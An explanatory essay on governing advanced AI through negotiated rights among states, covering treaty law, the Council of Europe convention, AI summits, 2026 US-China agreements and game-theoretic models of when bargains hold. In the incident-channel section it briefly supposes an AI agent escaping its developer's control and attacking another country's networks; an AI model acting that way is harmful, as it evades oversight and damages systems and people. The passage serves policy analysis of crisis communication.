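# Negotiated rights and agreements as a foundation for governing advanced AI

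## What does it mean to govern AI by negotiated rights?

Governing AI by negotiated rights means basing the rules for advanced AI on bargains among the states and companies that build it. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and no world government has authority over those companies or their home states. International rules therefore have to be agreed on or imposed by one party on the rest. Under a system of negotiated rights, states and companies bargain over limits on what they build, access to technology, votes, inspections and shares of the benefits. A negotiated right is an entitlement that a state or company holds because others agreed to it in such a bargain. The phrase is a working label, not a legal term of art.

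A government might want a right against a foreign government because AI can cause harm across borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that misuse and accidents in one country can harm others, so a country's own regulation may not protect it. They add that states which expect geopolitical gains from rapid AI development may regulate too little. A government that fears a rival will do this can try to secure restraint by offering something the rival wants.

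### A bargain between two states

Suppose state A leads in AI and state B is close behind. A accepts a cap on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The cap might be 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a figure that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals. In return, B opens its data centres to A's inspectors, who look for signs that B is secretly trying to overtake A while the cap is in force.

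Each side's promise gives the other a right. B may now insist that A's developers stay below the cap, and A may send inspectors into buildings that B could previously have kept closed. If B turns the inspectors away, A has grounds to lift its cap, and if A's developers train above the cap, B has grounds to refuse inspections. This reciprocity gives each side a motive to keep its promise for as long as it values what it gets in return, though a side that grows strong enough to do without the deal may lose that motive (the commitment problem).

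As it stands, the bargain is badly made. B cannot check A's training runs. A's inspectors can count B's chips and read its logs, but B has accepted no cap, so a huge training run in B would not break any promise. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue more generally that people ignore rules that nobody enforces, that enforcement without verification invites hidden evasion, and that verification without a clear rule has no benchmark. A and B would probably each end up with a cap and a team of inspectors.

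The compute threshold will also soon be out of date, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold, using broad tests of what models can do with less compute than before. A and B must then agree on who sits on the panel and whether either of them may block a change. B may also ask for chips or access to A's models, and both will want to know how they can leave the agreement.

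By this point the two states are trading most of the rights that could figure in an AI agreement. There are six kinds:

- Limits and quotas entitle the holder to restraint by others. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an agreement to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.
- Access and benefits entitle the holder to use AI, to share in income from it or to help build it. Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would bring cutting-edge systems to underserved societies.
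- Votes and vetoes give the holder a say in joint decisions, such as B's power to block an increase in A's cap.
- Inspection lets the holder check what others do. Altman and his co-authors wanted an international authority to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or compute, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes.
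- Retaliation lets the holder answer a breach, for instance by halting chip deliveries to a partner whose developers exceed the cap.
- Exit lets the holder leave lawfully, for instance after six months' notice.

If A keeps to its cap, every country is safer, including countries that gave nothing in return, and A cannot withhold that safety from any of them. But a supplier can withhold chips or models from individual countries, so it can offer access in exchange for restraint. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that access could draw states into a system of rules.

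A negotiated right is worth more than a permission. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of licence applications to sell China chips that perform no better than Nvidia's H200. The think tank IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Washington made the rule and can repeal it, so a Chinese buyer with a licence holds a permission. China would hold a negotiated right if it had secured the same chips under a treaty in return for limiting its own training runs.

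### What makes the bargain law

Most of the relevant law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. Much of it restates customary law, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, and customary rules apply even to states that never joined the convention. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A document called a "declaration" could therefore be binding if the states meant it to be.

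A treaty binds a state only if the state consents to it. Signing is enough if the negotiating states intend it to be. Otherwise a state signs first and consents later by ratifying, usually after domestic approval. Between signing and ratifying, it has a narrower duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which lasts until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A government that signed a treaty capping compute and then rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying would be on weak legal ground, unless it had first announced that it would not join. Once the treaty is in force, a party must perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

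A treaty between states A and B creates no obligation for state C unless C accepts that obligation expressly and in writing. Rights are easier to extend, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that C assents to a right the parties mean to give it. A and B can thus offer C the use of their models by treaty, but they cannot cap C's training runs without its written acceptance, unless the cap becomes customary law over time.

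The convention also supplies default rules for retaliation and exit. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, by unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating an essential provision, the other may suspend or end it. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. That is a long time in the AI industry, where the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a set of trackers from a research group that measures AI progress. Negotiators would therefore do well to write their own exit terms.

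None of this binds companies directly, since the convention covers treaties between states. If A accepts a cap, A must impose it on its developers by statute, licence or some other domestic rule. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry that could be used to apply such a rule. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using unregistered ones. Because of the penalties on buyers, foreign developers would also have to register to gain access to the market. Officials could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Companies can also take on duties by contract, which courts enforce under national law.

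### Who would have to be at the table

Few parties are indispensable to an agreement on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms. A cap on training that left out either the United States or China would leave a leading AI developer free to carry on. The two governments have held talks on AI.

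Any agreement that works by counting or rationing chips would also need the main countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists a single supplier, ASML of the Netherlands, for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japan and the Netherlands have already joined the United States in restricting exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so the parties might have to reach TSMC through export rules or contracts.

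China's own chip industry does not yet offer a way around limits on chip supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips passing illegally through Malaysia, so a quota on chips would also depend on customs officers in countries that build no frontier AI. It is also an open question whether a bargain among so few parties would be legitimate for everyone else.

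### Other foundations for AI governance

A state can also govern AI without a bargain, by passing laws that may have effects abroad. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, class this as unilateral extraterritorial regulation and cite the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union rules to other jurisdictions. National law is quicker to make than a treaty, and courts and police can enforce it. But its reach abroad depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in that state's market. A registry like Hadfield's would do little about a laboratory that trains a model for its own government and never offers it in the registering country.

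A state that dominated AI would not need anyone else's consent to govern it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) noted that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. They also warned that the prospect of winning outright drives states to race, that racing rewards those most cavalier about risk, and that a monopoly could turn into permanent totalitarianism. Based on the compute figures, the United States is the obvious candidate for dominance, which gives other states a reason to resist such an arrangement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement US dominance.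 On this reading, rivals would be unlikely to consider an AI scheme fair if it locked in one nation's lead.

Company self-regulation requires the least from governments. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever saw it as a first step, with companies voluntarily adopting parts of what an international agency might one day require. But a company can release itself from a promise it made only to itself, and nobody else has a claim against it. A related weakness, which Hadfield points out, is that governments mostly know only what companies have chosen to disclose about how they build these models and how the models behave.

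Universal human rights are the opposite of negotiated ones, because a person has them without offering anything in return. Maas and Villalobos report that many international lawyers think existing law, including human rights law, already covers AI. States wrote much of that law into treaties, but it does not work like a trade. The Vienna Convention bars a state from answering a breach of a humanitarian treaty by suspending the provisions that protect people. It also voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, one from which no state may depart, so two governments could not lawfully bargain such protections away. But a right to life or to privacy is too general to give a regulator a figure for the largest permissible training run, and someone still has to settle that figure with the other countries that train models.

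These foundations can support one another. An AI treaty would need national law to bind companies, and human rights would limit what its parties may trade.

### Early history of the idea

Proposals for AI treaties are older than the current industry. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) discussed a dispute over using regulation to slow the arrival of human-level AI. Some writers favoured this, while others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, as it had sometimes defeated efforts against nuclear proliferation. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. They wrote that a bomb needs rare materials and large specialised plants, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and that a state that cheated successfully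 might become too strong to punish. The worry about cheating still applies, but the one about materials has weakened because frontier AI now depends on chips that very few companies can make. Recent proposals would control those chips much as nuclear treaties control fissile material.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) returned to the subject with a paper on a possible AI treaty and on arms races towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically useful mental work. The subject drew wider attention in 2023. In May, OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In July, Ho and colleagues set out four models of an international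 institution. By September, Maas and Villalobos had reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions in seven categories. Several categories, such as scientific panels, involve no trade of rights. The closest to a bargain are bodies that would enforce restrictions and bodies that would distribute access. Maas and Villalobos also warned that such proposals often understate how much global governance has changed since the famous precedents were set up. States now tend to extend existing institutions, and the United States in particular has moved away from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

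## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The treaty does not limit how capable AI may become. The other main agreements, which have less legal force, are summit declarations, a UN discussion forum and, since September 2026, understandings between the United States and China that mostly commit the two governments to talk.

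### The Council of Europe convention

The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Negotiations began in 2022 in the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Council's 46 members negotiated with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

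Negotiators argued longest over whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States wanted it to cover public bodies and to let each state decide whether to extend it to business, while the European Commission wanted companies included. Under the compromise in Article 3, a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Civil society groups objected that this was too lenient on companies. The loose wording probably made it easier for the United States to sign, but it makes the duty hard to enforce, because a party that picks its own measures can nearly always say that they are appropriate.

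Governments reached a similar compromise on national security. A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also generally excludes research on unreleased systems, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore usually not cover a frontier model in training until its developer put it into use, and it would not cover a model built for an army even after that point.

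Within those limits, the convention imposes real but general obligations. Parties must uphold principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must give people a way to complain to an authority when an AI system has significantly affected their human rights, and people should be told, where the context calls for it, that they are dealing with a machine. Each party must also keep a procedure for assessing and reducing risks, and consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

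Most of these entitlements belong to individuals, who would claim them through national law. Governments get much less from one another. Each party has a seat in a Conference of the Parties and must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning should settle the matter through negotiation or other peaceful means. No party has the right to inspect another's laboratories, and none has accepted restraints in exchange for access to anything. A party can leave with about three months' notice, while the default under the Vienna Convention is twelve.

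The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature, and Japan, Canada and Switzerland followed in early 2025, but a year after the opening no signatory had ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified is obliged only to refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. A state that ratifies early has no further obligations under the convention until it enters into force.

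### Summit declarations and the UN dialogue

The AI summits have included more of the governments that matter, but their agreements are not legally binding. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration commits them to cooperate in identifying risks, but does not require them to regulate any model or show one to anyone else. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety.

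The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting a rule. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards shared thresholds, meaning levels of risk from frontier AI that would be severe without safeguards. China did not join that statement. Sixteen companies also made their own safety promises at the summit. An agreed threshold would have given governments a standard for judging one another, but the Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce one. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The next summit, held in India in February 2026, also ended in a non-binding declaration.

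A government that ignores such a declaration breaks no law, and the others gain no right to retaliate. The declarations may still be of some use to later negotiators. In the Bletchley Declaration, both leading AI powers publicly admitted that the danger exists, which makes it a little harder for either to dismiss the subject.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly decided to create a panel of 40 independent scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was set for Geneva in July 2026, with another in New York in 2027. The panel assesses the evidence, and the Dialogue gives governments and other interested groups a place to discuss it. Both cover only civilian AI. Every state has the right to attend the Dialogue and speak, which matters to countries that the earlier summits left out. The Dialogue makes no rules for states to vote on, and its co-chairs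 produce a summary of the discussion. The United States has little interest in anything stronger. In September 2025, a White House official told the Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

The United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. Under President Biden, their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to launch AI talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

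Those talks took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. They were part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This may matter because officials who are already negotiating over tariffs can offer each other concessions that a panel of AI experts could not.

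At the end of the visit, late on 25 September, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are close to translations of each other, with a few differences.

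| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
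| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not imply that the two governments have begun to negotiate about superintelligence in the researchers' sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. Beijing's text, published a day later, kept "AI". The difference in wording has no substantive effect, but it is a small reason not to treat one government's account of an agreement as the agreement itself.

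Under both texts, each government can expect the other to attend another exchange of views and help set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither text limits training, grants a right to inspect, or offers chips or access to models. That same week, the two governments extended a trade truce by two months and kept working on a pledge to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the tariff talks, each side gives up revenue and protection in return for a matching concession, and the truce has an end date that forces them to negotiate again. The AI provisions include neither matching concessions nor an end date.

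The parallel press statements promising an exchange of views are also unlikely to be a treaty, and look much more like political commitments. Under international law, whether a text is a treaty depends on what the parties intended. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain created binding obligations, but those ministers had signed a single document recording what each state had accepted.

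### The incident channel

The incident channel comes closer to a working institution than anything else agreed in Washington. Commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". If an AI agent built in one country escaped its developer's control and began attacking computer networks in the other, the victim might well mistake this for a deliberate attack by a foreign government. A prompt warning from the agent's country of origin could prevent retaliation and help the victim's engineers stop the agent.

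The channel does not yet have rules to ensure such a warning. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

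As publicly described, the AI channel between China and the United States allows each government to warn the other about an accident but does not require it to. A government embarrassed by an accident at one of its leading companies would have an obvious reason to stay quiet, though the channel is still useful when one side wants to send a warning. By contrast, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, gives its parties a right to be warned about nuclear accidents. A party must notify others when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety, and must supply details such as the time and place.

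China's Foreign Ministry also said that China and the United States would sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications, though its one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements could stabilize relations more durably than personal diplomacy between the leaders. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was less hopeful about AI in particular. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a way to compete makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump had described AI in competitive terms that same month, saying that whoever wins with AI wins.

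### Shenzhen and human control of military AI

The leaders met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit on the military use of AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

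Bessent described it in more than one way. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. These are different rules. If a general ordered an attack by a swarm of drones that then picked their own targets, the attack would satisfy the rule about launching operations, because a human launched it. It would break the rule about "any military decisions" if choosing a target counts as one. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who only watches a screen.

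Beijing's account does not settle the matter, because it does not mention military AI. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it covers civilian AI, but weaker because Xinhua presents it as something Xi urged on both countries, not something they had agreed. Xi had used almost the same phrase in Washington in September, and Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated it in October.

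Bessent may be right despite the silence, since leaders often agree on more than their governments publish, and human control of weapons is consistent with what Xi has said in public. But the silence leaves the United States with little to hold China to. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. An unwritten agreement can still bind under customary law if both sides meant to create a legal duty, but the public evidence of what was promised comes from only one side. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

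If both governments are sincere, each has accepted a duty of restraint in return for the same restraint by the other, which is the basic form of a negotiated right. The duty would extend the principle of human control, which Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons in 2024, to all major military operations. It would also be easy to accept, since few commanders would want software to start a war without their approval. It would not limit how capable either side's AI may become.

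### Did the November exchange take place?

Under the September texts, another exchange on AI was due by or in November. On 10 November, in a speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place.

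It is unclear whether officials then held a separate session. The leaders' own conversation may have served as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's CNBC interview mentions a separate session, shared testing methods or a working incident channel. Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that covers far more than AI.

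American and Chinese leaders disagreed about regulation. Trump warned in Shenzhen that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September he had already said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Wang Yi had called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". China's position is more open to a treaty, but it is also the natural one for the country that is behind, since common rules would constrain the country that is ahead more.

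Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. The United States imposed the new restrictions unilaterally, whereas a government that wanted to trade chips for limits on training would have held them back to use in negotiations. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

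### China's organisation and the nine-government accord

Both powers are also building arrangements that exclude the other, or at least do not depend on it. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Xi promoted the idea of a global AI body at the APEC summit in South Korea later that year (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). By the time of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

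Joining an organisation differs from partnering with China, and members' rights would depend on the organisation's charter. The charter could give poorer countries votes on standards or a claim to models and training. Many of them would find that attractive, since they build no frontier AI and have little say in how others build it. Or it could set up a forum in which China offers help on its own terms and may withdraw it. Either way, the body could not limit most of the world's frontier development without the United States.

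China has used its year as host of APEC to the same end. In July, APEC's members, including the United States, adopted a statement in Chengdu that sets out a framework for regional cooperation on AI. On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat chairing APEC's senior officials, announced that members had reached an important consensus on AI. He did not disclose what they had agreed, so the consensus cannot yet count as a source of rights or duties.

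The American counterpart is an accord on supply chains. In mid-November 2026, the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays the report in a single sentence, without the partners' names or the accord's terms. It is therefore unclear whether any government took on a binding duty, such as matching American export controls.

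The accord's importance would depend largely on which eight countries are members. If they include the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, the group controls much of what a future treaty would have to count or ration. Its members could then offer China supplies in return for limits. As described, however, the accord is an agreement among suppliers about China, which is not a party to it. It gives China no obligations or rights, and one more reason to build its own chips.

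## When does a bargain between rivals hold?

Even a binding treaty between the United States and China would have no police force to enforce it. A bargain between them therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when that is the case.

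### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose states A and B have agreed to cap their training runs, and each must decide whether to comply or secretly exceed the cap. If both comply, each gets a benefit of 3. A state that cheats while the other complies pulls ahead and gets 5, and the state it deceives gets 0. If both cheat, they are back in a race, which is worth 1 to each.

| | B complies | B cheats |
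|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0), and the dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S. A does better by cheating whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Employees of AI companies describe their own situation in these terms. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, and signatories acknowledged that it was not viable for any laboratory to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

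The game changes if the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a state that rushes ahead is likely to lose control of what it builds. A then does best by complying if B complies (3 against 2) and by cheating if B cheats (1 against 0). This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each on their own. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that international competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who stays, but each has to believe that the partner will stay. With the payoffs above, A should comply only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. Wagman (2026) makes a similar argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, where heSays restraint under a safety pact is rational only if each side is confident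 enough that the other is also constrained.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a game in which two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated AGI programme. Accelerating improves a country's chance of building AGI first, but imposes a shared cost on both countries because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The country then gains 16 from accelerating, before the shared cost is subtracted (20% of the difference of 80). The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 16, and in a stag hunt if it is above 16.

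A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), reaches a similar result for superintelligence. If the winner loses control of its system with probability p, the expected harm of racing against a rival that has paused outweighs the expected gain once p exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. For someone who judges D to be nine times W, the threshold is 10%.

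These results depend on what governments believe. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% would prefer to match a rival's pause only if they thought catastrophe was more than 49 times as bad as victory is good. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risk in the same way. If only one of them sees the situation as a stag hunt, it will expect the other to cheat and will race too.

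### Repetition and delay

States usually deal with each other many times, which lets them punish cheating later. How much that threat matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a state gives to a payoff one round from now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 in the next round counts as 90 today.

Suppose A and B both comply until one of them cheats, after which both cheat for ever (a "grim trigger"). Permanent compliance is worth R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and then P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

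δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. This result requires that neither side know which round will be the last. In a known final round, neither side fears punishment, so both cheat. That removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the start. This is why an agreement with a fixed end date and no prospect of renewal is weak.

Cheating also takes time to discover. If the cheater collects T for k rounds before the other side responds, the condition becomes

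δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If cheating goes undetected for four rounds (k = 4), δ must be at least about 0.84 for the agreement to hold. A state with a δ of 0.7 would keep the agreement if it expected to be caught at once, but break it if it expected to go undetected for four rounds. Verification, which is how each side checks the other, matters because it reduces k.

### When cheating can win for good

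So far the deceived state has always been able to retaliate. An AI developer that cheats might instead build a system so capable that its home state never has to fear retaliation again. Let q be the probability that one round of cheating wins such a prize, and V the prize's value. Compliance then survives only if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qV + (1 − q)P/(1 − δ)]

With δ = 0.9, permanent compliance is worth 30. If the prize is worth 50, the same as collecting the temptation payoff of 5 in every round forever, compliance holds only if q is at most about 0.44. If the prize is worth 100, that limit falls to about 0.20.

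Patience solves the ordinary version of the problem but helps little here, because a patient state cares more about both future cooperation and permanent victory. Even if δ rises almost to 1, and the value of the prizes rises with it, the limits on q rise only to 0.5 and 0.22.

Slow detection does more damage than before, because each hidden round is another chance to win outright. Suppose every round of cheating has a 10% chance of winning the prize of 100. If B catches A after one round, cheating is worth about 22 to A, and A is better off complying. If B takes two rounds to catch A, cheating is worth about 32, and A is better off cheating.

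The size of q is disputed. An article in AI Frontiers reports that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. The article replies that a country which automated AI research could speed it up so much that a small lead became an overwhelming one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test so complex an attack and the defender could respond with decoys and other delivery systems. Nor would it provide a perfect defence. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make conquest safe, but it is less reassuring about economic dominance, since a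 country can fall far behind its rival economically while its missiles still deter an invasion.

Governments act on what they believe q to be. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a leader who fears a rival is close to a disarming capability may attack first, even if the capability is a fantasy.

In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives at random and ends the game. Countries find it easier to cooperate when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. So an agreement is easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, but that is when governments feel the least need for one.

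### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80, called the bargaining range, leaves both better off than war. The same reasoning applies to an AI race, which uses up money and reduces safety.

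One reason states may miss the range is private information. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%, A will want at least 70 and B at least 60, which together is more than there is to share. They could compare evidence, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, so neither can take the other's word. Unreleased AI models make this worse because a government cannot see a rival's best system or easily prove what its own can do.

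Fearon is less convinced that some prizes cannot be divided, since states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. First place in AI looks indivisible, but rivals can divide chips, votes and shares of income.

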